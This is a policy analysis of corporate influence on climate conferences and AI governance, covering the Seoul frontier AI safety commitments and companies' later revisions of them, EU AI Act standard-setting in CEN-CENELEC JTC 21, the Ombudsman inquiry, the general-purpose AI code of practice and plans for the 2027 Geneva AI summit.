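AI has no equivalent of a net zero target that a host could ask sponsors to meet. The host could instead accept only companies that have kept their promises from earlier summits. It could also publish what each sponsor pays and bar sponsors from organising sessions. A smaller event, like the one at Bletchley, would need less sponsorship.

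### Investment announcements

Business deals at a COP can serve its purpose, because cutting emissions takes a lot of investment in power grids, factories and transport. The oil and gas deals in the leaked COP28 briefing notes did not serve that purpose. At AI summits, the largest deals have been for data centres, which increase the supply of AI without making it safer.

| Event | Announcement | What is known of delivery |
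|---|---|---|
| COP26, 2021 | financial firms with $130 trillion in assets join a net zero alliance | its banking group shut down in October 2025 |
| COP28, 2023 | the UAE creates ALTÉRRA, a $30 billion climate fund | $6.5 billion allocated at launch |
| Paris AI summit, 2025 | €109 billion for AI in France | specific projects worth less than a fifth of that confirmed by May 2025 |
| New Delhi AI summit, 2026 | $110 billion from Reliance and $100 billion from Adani, two Indian conglomerates | too early to judge; the plans run for seven years and until 2035 |

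The Glasgow figure of $130 trillion was the most misleading, because it was the total of everything the firms owned or managed, not money they had set aside for climate projects. The largest American banks began leaving the banking group in December 2024.

The Paris total was more concrete, but it combined plans at very different stages. The UAE promised €30–50 billion for a data centre campus, and the gap between those two figures was larger than most of the other projects. The Canadian investor Brookfield promised €20 billion. Less than a fifth of the total was confirmed within three months, which isn't a bad start for projects that take years to build. India's total is harder to interpret because companies also used the summit to promote earlier plans, such as Google's $15 billion data centre hub in Visakhapatnam, which dated from October 2025.

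A host that judges a summit by the billions in investment announced there has a reason not to embarrass the investors. Holding the investment event on another date and under a different team would reduce this conflict of interest. For each deal, the host could publish who is paying, whether the money is new, when construction should start, and what the government has offered in return, such as cheap land or a faster grid connection. Somebody could then check a year later how much of each deal had gone ahead.

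### The Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter

Sultan Al Jaber's Presidency launched the charter at COP28 with 50 companies that produced more than 40% of the world's oil. ExxonMobil, Shell, Saudi Aramco and ADNOC all signed, and more than half of the signatories were state-owned. The companies promised to reach net zero emissions from their own operations by 2050. They also promised to end routine flaring (burning off unwanted gas at oil wells) and cut methane leaks from production to near zero by 2030.

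Bringing in so many state-owned companies was useful because campaigners and shareholders have little influence over them. Methane also warms the planet quickly, so stopping leaks would noticeably slow warming within decades.

But the charter leaves out the emissions from burning the oil and gas that these companies sell. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that producing, processing and transporting oil and gas caused just under 15% of energy-related emissions in 2022, and that using them caused about another 40%. So even if every producer joined and kept its word, the charter would cover only about a quarter of the emissions from oil and gas. Guterres said during the conference that the charter fell short for this reason.

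Later tracking doesn't show much progress. Using satellite data, the World Bank found that worldwide flaring rose to 151 billion cubic metres in 2024, the most since 2007. In 2025 the IEA reported that company and government pledges covered about 80% of oil and gas production, but only about 5% of output demonstrably met a near-zero methane standard. These figures cover the whole industry, so charter members may have done better than average. The charter's own progress reports depend on what members submit.

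Satellites make the flaring promise fairly easy to check because outsiders can see the flares without asking the company, but outsiders have no similar way to observe an AI company's unreleased models.

### The UN's tests for company pledges

A year before the charter, a UN expert group led by Catherine McKenna, a former Canadian environment minister, published recommendations on how to tell a serious net zero pledge from greenwashing. Its main demands were that a company should:

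- cover all its emissions, including those from the use of its products
- set targets for the next few years as well as for 2050
- publish a plan and report on progress every year
- have independent experts verify the results
- stop expanding fossil fuel supply
- lobby for climate policy, not against it.

The group also wanted governments to turn voluntary pledges into regulation, starting with the largest companies.

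These tests, except the one about expanding fossil fuel supply, apply reasonably well to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made in Seoul in May 2024. But AI risk has no common unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide, so it takes more judgement to decide whether a pledge covers the whole problem.

| Test | Decarbonization Charter | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the whole problem | no | largely, for severe risks from frontier models |
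| Near-term target | methane and flaring by 2030 | safety framework by February 2025, then nothing dated |
| Public plan | yes | yes, the framework |
| Independent verification | encouraged | optional |
| Consistent lobbying | not covered | not covered |

### What companies promised in Seoul

The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, were quite demanding. Companies promised to assess severe risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", during training. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, give examples, and explain how they would stay below them. If they couldn't stay below them, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. They were to publish a safety framework covering severe risks by the Paris summit.

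The same text lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the changes publicly. The requirement on outside involvement is even weaker, since companies only have to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others help to assess the risks.

Sixteen companies signed the commitments at first, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Samsung, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more organisations joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, bringing the total to 20.

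The deadline seems to have prompted some companies to act. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 published frameworks in the ten days before leaders met in Paris. But The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group that tracked the original 16 signatories, found that ten had not met every part of the commitment. It gave six of them an F, and its best grade was a B- for Anthropic. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecoms agency, divides the ten into four that partly complied and six that fell short. The Midas Project's grades are one campaign group's opinion, though anyone can check whether a framework exists.

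Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, later sorted the signatories like this:

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Had not published one | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

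IBM and Samsung also signed but appear on neither list. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories without a framework, which matches these six plus IBM and Samsung. All three Chinese signatories are among the eight.

Publishing a document on time was also only part of the promise. xAI released a draft with specific capability thresholds on the day of the deadline. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. xAI published the final framework in August without those thresholds. It had also released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's test results, despite its commitment to share its results.

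Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the frameworks could have been much better without new methods.

The low scores partly reflect the very high standard set by aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their rules. The study also scored documents, so a careful company that publishes little would do badly. Its researchers worked for SaferAI, which had helped to write G42's framework, which came third. Even so, the Seoul text stated that it should be possible to assess whether a company had breached a threshold, and outsiders often can't do this when frameworks use words like "severe" and "acceptable" instead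 of measurable limits.

### Changing the promises afterwards

The July 2026 AI Safety Index, a report card from the Future of Life Institute, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels. Companies did have good reasons to revise frameworks they wrote before their models had the relevant capabilities. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which got a failing grade, replied that the method penalised open models, whose customers choose their own safety controls.

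*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, commitment by commitment. Of the substantive changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to just under half when the 173 new commitments are included, because companies were also adding commitments while they loosened existing ones.

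The way companies described the changes is more worrying. The Seoul text allowed revisions only if companies were open about them. Yet for 64% of the important changes, companies did not clearly state in their own accounts what had changed and in which direction. The share falls to 30% if a vague reference to the kind of commitment involved is counted as enough. Companies were more likely to leave out a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%).

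Google DeepMind, for example, had one threshold for AI that could double the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024. It replaced the doubling with an unspecified acceleration from "historical rates", while its announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but not for its largest revision, in which Zhu found 86 important changes. Its announcement did explain at length why it had loosened some of its commitments.

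No second person checked Zhu's coding independently. The reliability checks used language models, all made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Agreement was high on whether a commitment had become weaker but lower on whether the company had announced the change properly, so the 64% is less certain than the 75%. Neither figure shows that anyone meant to hide anything.

Nobody outside the companies could stop these revisions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that no external body could object to Anthropic's revision of May 2025 or demand a justification for it. A summit host could at least have put the revisions on the next programme and asked the companies to explain them to the governments that had received the original promises.

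### New Delhi and the Paris Call

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Indian developers announced two commitments in New Delhi. They agreed to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI, which should help governments study its effects on jobs, and to improve how they test models in different languages and cultures. Both could be useful, but neither follows up on the thresholds from Seoul.

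The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security returned to the subject of severe risks. President Macron launched it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting outside the summit series. Around 50 people joined by video. Six countries signed, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part.

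Some commitments in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) go further than one might expect from a voluntary declaration. In the version on the Dutch government's page, companies promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Companies, governments and researchers also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Governments commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels.

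The Paris Call only requires companies to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Companies must be able to switch a model off, but the text sets no common risk limit at which they must do so. In that respect it is weaker than the Seoul commitments, which required each company to set its own limit. The French Center for AI Safety said the Paris Call lacked teeth, while SaferAI, which had given the Seoul frameworks low scores, endorsed it.

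Establishing who signed takes some work because the official lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the original six countries and ten companies, and states that the declaration remains open to others. The Dutch list adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI without explanation. The wording also differs. The Dutch page and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian page doesn't. A single official page with dated changes would have prevented these discrepancies.

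The Paris Call cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork, but companies could sign it without having kept them. Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments, and Stelling and colleagues listed it among the companies that never published the promised framework.

| Pledge | Deadline | Public document | Outside tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, access for pre-release testing | none | none | none |
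| Seoul commitments | February 2025 | safety framework | The Midas Project, on its own initiative |
| New Delhi commitments | none | usage statistics | none named |
| Paris Call | none | evaluation results | none named |

The Bletchley pledge shows how little outsiders can do when a pledge has no deadline or public document. Four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Nearly six months later, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI safety institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The public learned this from a journalist because the companies didn't have to publish anything.

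The Seoul commitments set a deadline of 10 February 2025, so anyone could see on that day which companies had published a framework. The deadline also gave The Midas Project an obvious date to publish its tracker. But the commitments didn't appoint anyone to monitor compliance, so the monitoring depended on a small non-profit deciding to do it. If the British and South Korean governments had appointed a monitor and paid for several years of reports, someone would also have been responsible for following later revisions to the frameworks.

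### The companies' case for voluntary promises

Companies can reasonably argue that voluntary commitments were faster than legislation. The Seoul commitments came six months after the first summit, and most of the large American developers had a framework within nine months after that. California's law on frontier AI took effect only in January 2026. Voluntary commitments can also cover companies in countries without such a law, although the Chinese signatories' record on the Seoul commitments is discouraging.

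Legislators then built on the frameworks. California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. If they make an important change, they must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires signatories to have a framework. This is close to what the UN expert group wanted for climate pledges, and it happened fairly quickly.

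If a company can be fined for breaking a framework it wrote itself, its lawyers have a reason to make the framework vaguer. It is too early to tell whether this is happening. Zhu found that companies failed to clearly announce 60% of important changes before California's law took effect and 67% afterwards, but that comparison covers only eight revisions. The law requires companies to explain why a framework changed, but they can do so without listing each commitment they weakened. Zhu therefore proposes requiring such a list, which a marked-up copy would largely provide.

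Even with a complete list of changes, a regulator couldn't tell whether the original threshold was any good. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Until someone other than the companies sets those limits, a developer can comply with its own framework and still take risks that a government would have refused.

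## Writing AI standards with companies at the table

A company that breaks a voluntary pledge may be embarrassed, but governments can often ignore a summit declaration without even embarrassment. Technical standards can have more force because laws rely on them. The EU's AI Act states its requirements in broad terms, and a company is legally presumed to meet them if it follows the matching harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. In 2024 the EU's highest court confirmed that such standards form part of EU law, although private organisations write them.

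AI standards also deal with questions that engineers can't settle alone. Suppose an employer uses an AI system to shortlist applicants from two groups of 100 people, with 50 qualified people in the first and 20 in the second. A system that never makes a mistake will shortlist 50% of the first group and 20% of the second. To make the rates equal, it would have to reject qualified people from the first group or accept unqualified people from the second. A standard on bias has to specify what counts as unfair or let each company choose. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that a draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026.

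The EU had previously used harmonised standards for product safety, for instance to limit how easily a toy can catch fire. The AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights, according to Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, two academics in Paris cited in *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory.

### From Article 17 to a finished standard

Article 17 of the AI Act was the first requirement to get a finished standard. The process had six steps:

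1. The law requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to have a quality management system. This means written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and reporting serious incidents. Article 17 lists the procedures but gives little detail on what each must contain.
2. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, for standards in ten areas, including quality management. It made the request in May 2023, over a year before the Act came into force, and issued a revised version in 2025.
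3. A working group of JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC had set up for AI in 2021, wrote a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025). Denmark's national standards body provided the secretariat.
4. The draft went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025. At this stage anyone can comment through a national standards body.
5. CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).
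6. The Commission cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October 2026, which gave it legal effect.

A company that follows EN 18286 is now presumed to comply with Article 17. It may comply in another way, but then it has to prove that it does. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* explains that the Act allows self-assessment for most high-risk systems, so nobody outside the company checks them before they go on sale. A company can therefore help write a standard, follow it, and certify its own compliance.

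Following the standard also doesn't guarantee a good result. Kris Shrishak, who took part in standard-setting for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every required step for detecting bias and still sell a harmful system. Sebastian Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, agreed that standards bodies tend to focus more on processes than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

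### What the Commission checks

The EU has good reasons to delegate detailed rules to private experts, but equally good reasons to keep control, because these rules are politically important. Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, call this a dilemma and study the formal and informal ways the Commission tries to influence the standards.

The European Commission had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21 in early 2026. They advise on the law but don't vote or draft. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission can also refuse to cite a finished standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after it has been cited.

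The best evidence that these checks work is that the European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable and JTC 21 had to write a new standard. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, already existed when JTC 21 was working on Article 17. Adopting it would have suited any multinational that already followed it, and Hallensleben said that global companies wanted European standards as close to international ones as possible. The Commission explained in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the international standard deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights.

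This shows that the Commission can reject a text that misunderstands the law, but it is less likely to catch one that fits the law and sets weak requirements. The Commission says it can't interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements, which are often vague. For instance, Article 9 requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system to be "acceptable". Several levels of protection could fit that word, and the committee has a lot of freedom to choose among them.

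### Late standards and a later law

The Commission originally wanted the AI standards by April 2025. EN 18286 arrived 15 months later, and JTC 21 was still working on others in December 2026. By then the EU had also postponed the rules that the standards support. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU moved the compliance deadline for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The deadline for AI built into products with their own safety rules is now August 2028.

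The Commission had argued for the delay partly because companies would struggle to comply without standards. A committee with many company employees had missed its deadline for writing them, which helped give companies 16 more months before the law applied to them. Companies may therefore have had a motive to work slowly, but no public evidence shows that any of them did. The difficulty of the work could also explain the missed deadline. The committee was writing the first standards of their kind, had started before legislators finished the law, and needed agreement among experts from many countries. The delay also hurt companies that wanted legal certainty.

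To catch up, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a small group of experts who were already active could finish the most delayed drafts. They also allowed publication straight after a successful public enquiry, without the usual second vote. Both measures save time, but a trade union or consumer group with one part-time expert has less chance to influence a text when a few people finish it quickly.

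### Who sits on the committee and who pays

Experts normally join JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. A company pays that body a membership fee and can then ask to join the national delegation. Anyone else can apply the same way, but a multinational can apply in every country where it has a branch. The experts discuss drafts in working groups and try to reach consensus, and then the national bodies vote on the result.

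According to Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, an expert from one company would sometimes defend a comment by a colleague from the same company who sat in another country's delegation. One anonymous expert described hearing similar opinions from people from seven countries and said, "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." This resembles how oil company staff get into a COP on government badges, except that experts on JTC 21 also help draft the standards.

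Companies also have an advantage at the start of drafting, which Shrishak said often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company with an internal policy on the subject can submit it, and the others then spend their time amending that text. If the final standard stays close to the original policy, the company will also spend less to comply.

EU law gives four organisations a recognised role in standard-setting, and the Commission gives them money every year for their work on all standards, including AI:

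| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | small companies | €1.65 million | leads the working group that wrote EN 18286 |
| ANEC | consumers | €1.37 million | has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | environmental groups | €833,000 | mostly monitors |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | workers | €366,000 | leads the inclusiveness task group |

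These are real positions, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC's experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. Public money also supported at least one of the people who led work on the standard. The EU pays for individual experts through a programme called StandICT, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists one of its fellows as convenor for EN 18286.

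Four grants totalling about €4.2 million are still little money for work on standards for everything from toys to machinery. The Commission's evaluation of the system found that EU funding mostly offsets these organisations' costs, but they still struggle with the long process and a shortage of people who understand standards. Hallensleben also said that large companies typically have more resources than non-profit groups, even when the groups mobilise everything they can.

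Companies sometimes provide the venue too. JTC 21 held a plenary meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office in February 2024. The Commission said that the Irish standards body had chosen the venue and that a university hosted the next plenary, in Bath. The venue is unlikely to have changed a standard, but a committee writing rules that apply to Microsoft could easily have met somewhere else.

### Counting the companies

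Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources to find out who was on the JTC 21 committee, and found 143 people who claimed to be involved.

| Type of member | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, which usually had one representative each. Nearly a quarter worked for American companies, which often had several. Microsoft, IBM and China's Huawei each had four current employees among the representatives.

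The main weakness of this method is that people choose what to put on LinkedIn. A consultant has a reason to advertise a seat on the committee, while a civil servant may have none. The Commission said at the time that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts (it now has over 300). If none of the people the researchers missed in January 2025 came from business, the 78 business members they found would have made up no more than 39% of the committee. The count therefore doesn't prove that business had a majority. The researchers also counted all consultants as business, though some may have worked for public clients.

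In its written reply to the researchers in January 2025, the Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and defended this as normal for technical standards. It added that more civil society experts were taking part than for other safety laws.

In February 2026, the Commission gave a different picture in its reply to the European Ombudsman. It cited a survey of JTC 21's working groups in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The survey began in March 2025, so the committee's makeup may have changed as it grew. But "independents" could include self-employed consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory would probably have counted as business. The results are on a platform that only members can open, so outsiders can't check how many people replied or who counted as independent.

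Even an accurate head count would be a limited measure of influence, because some experts write whole chapters while others only follow the emails. A better measure would be to compare the first draft of a standard with the companies' contributions and then track which comments the working group accepted. The committee has these documents but doesn't publish them.

### What the committee keeps confidential

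Under CEN and CENELEC's internal regulations, working documents, including early drafts and experts' contributions, should stay within the bodies that cooperate in the work. The public can't see the minutes either. Under their code of conduct, experts who use information from a meeting that isn't in the official minutes must not reveal who else took part or who those people work for. One participant from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules were so broad they prevented even discussing who was on the committee.

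The official list shows members each other's names and national standards bodies, but not their employers. Consultants don't have to declare publicly who is paying them. Someone working for an American software company could therefore appear on the list only as an expert from Ireland.

In a reply the Commission forwarded to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry, which is open to everyone. They also said they had done far more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The newsletter is useful but can't replace the documents. The December issue of ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) warns readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details.

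Some confidentiality is reasonable, since an engineer may be more willing to admit that a test doesn't work if the remark won't appear in the press. CEN and CENELEC's members also sell the finished standards, so they don't want drafts circulating for free. But neither reason explains why the public can't know which companies have experts on the committee.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 (case 1974/2025/MIK). It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests.

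The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In the opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she asked 13 questions and requested documents for inspection, including a list of members with their employers. She also challenged the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. The EU's highest court had ruled in 2016 that the Commission must monitor their work in detail.

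The Commission's reply of February 2026 accepted that duty and described its observers and reviews. On transparency it gave little ground:

- It said it held no document showing the experts' affiliations.
- It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the court's ruling on public access to standards doesn't cover drafts or minutes.
- It said that releasing preparatory documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.
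- It rejected the rules it uses for its own expert groups because their members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI companies.

The second argument is legally reasonable but awkward in practice, since people can see how a rule was made only after it has taken effect. The last argument is weak. The Commission's rules require people it appoints in a personal capacity to declare their interests. Companies can join its expert groups openly as organisations with an interest, and the Commission publishes their names. JTC 21 could do the same and keep all its industry experts.

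Anjinho wrote to the Commission on 30 April, thanking it for clarifying its monitoring role but saying that important questions about transparency remained. In the letter, which accompanies the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), she asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

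On 25 November 2026, Anjinho found no maladministration, according to the official summary, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions.

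Two days later the Ombudsman's office announced the result under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The complainant had lost on the main charge but got support for one of its demands. The headline is accurate, but someone who read only that could easily think the Commission had lost the case. The Ombudsman can't force the Commission to adopt the suggestions. She is also examining the appointment of the EU's industrial AI envoy.

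The inquiry still got the Commission to put its monitoring on record, including the number of observers and the criteria for its reviews. It also showed that the Commission, which has to supervise the process, can't tell from its own records whom the experts work for.

### The code of practice

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that frontier AI companies develop. No harmonised standard existed for these models, so the EU organised a code of practice. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the law, although it doesn't give them the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

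The Commission appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, was among them. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations registered to take part. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final code came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

| | JTC 21 | Code of practice |
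|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | experts, many from companies | independent chairs |
| Names of the drafters | not public | public |
| Drafts | public at the enquiry stage | three public drafts before the final text |
| Companies' access | as members of working groups | written comments and separate workshops |

The separate workshops for companies that provide general-purpose models caused most of the controversy. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl said that the companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" and that the rules for advanced AI had become weaker as a result, according to Euronews (2025). Other participants mostly attended large online meetings where they could submit questions and vote on which ones the chairs should answer. The two groups also argued that the Commission should not have hired a consultancy with a commercial interest in the subject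 to help with the process.

The reasons for hearing companies as witnesses at an AI summit are also reasons to hold these workshops. But a meeting only for model providers excludes the people who could dispute their answers.

The chairs published their drafts, so readers can trace what changed. Early versions included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that providers of the most advanced models had to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. Civil society groups objected, and the final code again required companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when identifying systemic risks. However, the only risks that every such provider must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

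This fits the claim that companies weakened the text, since they had argued for a narrower list, but the chairs may instead have wanted to focus on dangers specific to the most capable models. The drafts show when the change happened but not who persuaded the chairs. We would need the companies' comments and a record of the workshops to find out.

Not all the companies with special access liked the result. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. This suggests the chairs didn't just write what the industry wanted, although a company may also refuse to sign a weak text because it opposes regulation in general.

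By requiring a safety framework, the code turns part of what companies promised voluntarily in Seoul into something the Commission can check. Providers of the most advanced models must state in the framework who is responsible for managing risk. The text still leaves a lot open to interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis that its digital department published in October 2026, covers a single commitment and includes a detailed checklist for dividing four kinds of responsibility within a company. Whoever writes such guidance has some influence over how demanding the code is, so access still matters after the chairs finish drafting.

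### Where the drafts come from

Companies can also shape a European standard before JTC 21 starts work on it. The main international committee on AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, was set up in 2017, four years before JTC 21. Its members are national standards bodies, and the American one provides the secretariat. Its first chair, Wael William Diab, was a senior director at Huawei when he took the job. SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission found unsuitable for Article 17.

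JTC 21 can adopt other SC 42 standards, and the Commission accepts that some may fit European law, partly because European experts helped to write them. Reusing them saves work and spares companies from following different rules in each market. But small companies, academics and civil society groups find it even harder to take part at the international level. A group that concentrates on JTC 21 may discover that SC 42 made the important choices several years earlier.

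Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes technical papers on subjects such as how to assess dangerous capabilities and what a safety framework should contain. The forum is further from public control than a standards body, and no law refers to its papers. The papers can still influence standards because few other organisations have practical experience with these tests, so a committee looking for existing practice will probably start with what the companies already do. That can help if the practice is good, but the committee could also end up treating whatever the biggest companies found convenient as best practice.

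### A second, public track

Academics in Birmingham have proposed adding a second, public track to the existing process. The idea is appealing because it could leave experts to work out how to measure bias or test a system's accuracy, while a public body decides how much bias or error people should have to accept.

In the hiring example, a public track could decide whether equal selection rates matter more than equal error rates, which is a political choice. But the political and technical decisions overlap. Somebody has to define a "qualified" applicant before anyone can calculate an error rate, and if employers have undervalued one group in the past, error rates based on their records will reflect that bias. An expert committee that defines "qualified" could therefore make the most important choice while appearing to settle a technical detail.

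A public track would also need safeguards against the problems of the current one. Companies have the staff to answer every consultation, and their trade associations can answer as well. The track would have to publish submissions and fund groups that can't afford to take part. It would also take time, which is a serious drawback when the standards are already so late. It makes most sense for the standards on bias, risk management and human oversight, and would be excessive for those that few people want to debate publicly, such as record-keeping formats.

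The AI Act already contains something similar. Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" if the harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, and following these also gives a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to use this power, though it would reconsider if it found a finished standard unsatisfactory. A public track could advise the Commission on what such a specification should require. That would give the track's work a legal route into the rules and make the threat to replace a weak standard more believable.

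This wouldn't remove company influence, since the Commission also meets lobbyists. But the Commission has to answer to the European Parliament and respond to requests for its documents under EU law. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with neither obligation.

### What a membership list would change

The COPs have problems with company access, but they are more open than JTC 21 about who takes part. The UN publishes a list of participants, which Kick Big Polluters Out used for its counts, while Corporate Europe Observatory had to search LinkedIn to identify JTC 21's participants. As a result, people disagree about whether business has a majority on JTC 21. They also argue about whether an employee of a wind power company belongs in the COP count, but there both sides can see that the person attended.

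Most company representatives at a COP try to persuade the governments that negotiate the text, whereas those on JTC 21 help write the standards. JTC 21 gives companies a more direct role than a COP does but discloses less about them. The Commission can refuse JTC 21's finished text, a safeguard that a COP lacks.

CEN and CENELEC could keep disclosure simple by publishing how many experts each company, consultancy, university and campaign group has on the committee, and through which countries they joined. Leaving out individual names would avoid most of the data protection problem that the Commission raised. Consultants would have to name any client who pays for their work on the standard. The list would show if one company had experts in seven national delegations, and the committee could then decide to treat them as a single voice when judging whether it has reached consensus.

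CEN and CENELEC could publish this list voluntarily, as the Ombudsman would like, or the EU could require it. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new law on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. The European Parliament and national governments could add this requirement to the new law, and it would then apply to standards in every field, including AI.

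## Checking the plan for the Geneva summit of June 2027

The next AI summit is six months away, so its host still has time to publish the kind of information that JTC 21 keeps confidential. Switzerland will hold the summit at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The main announcement so far is the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is the government's delegate. The main event should cost about 6 million Swiss francs. The government promises that sponsors' money won't influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes.

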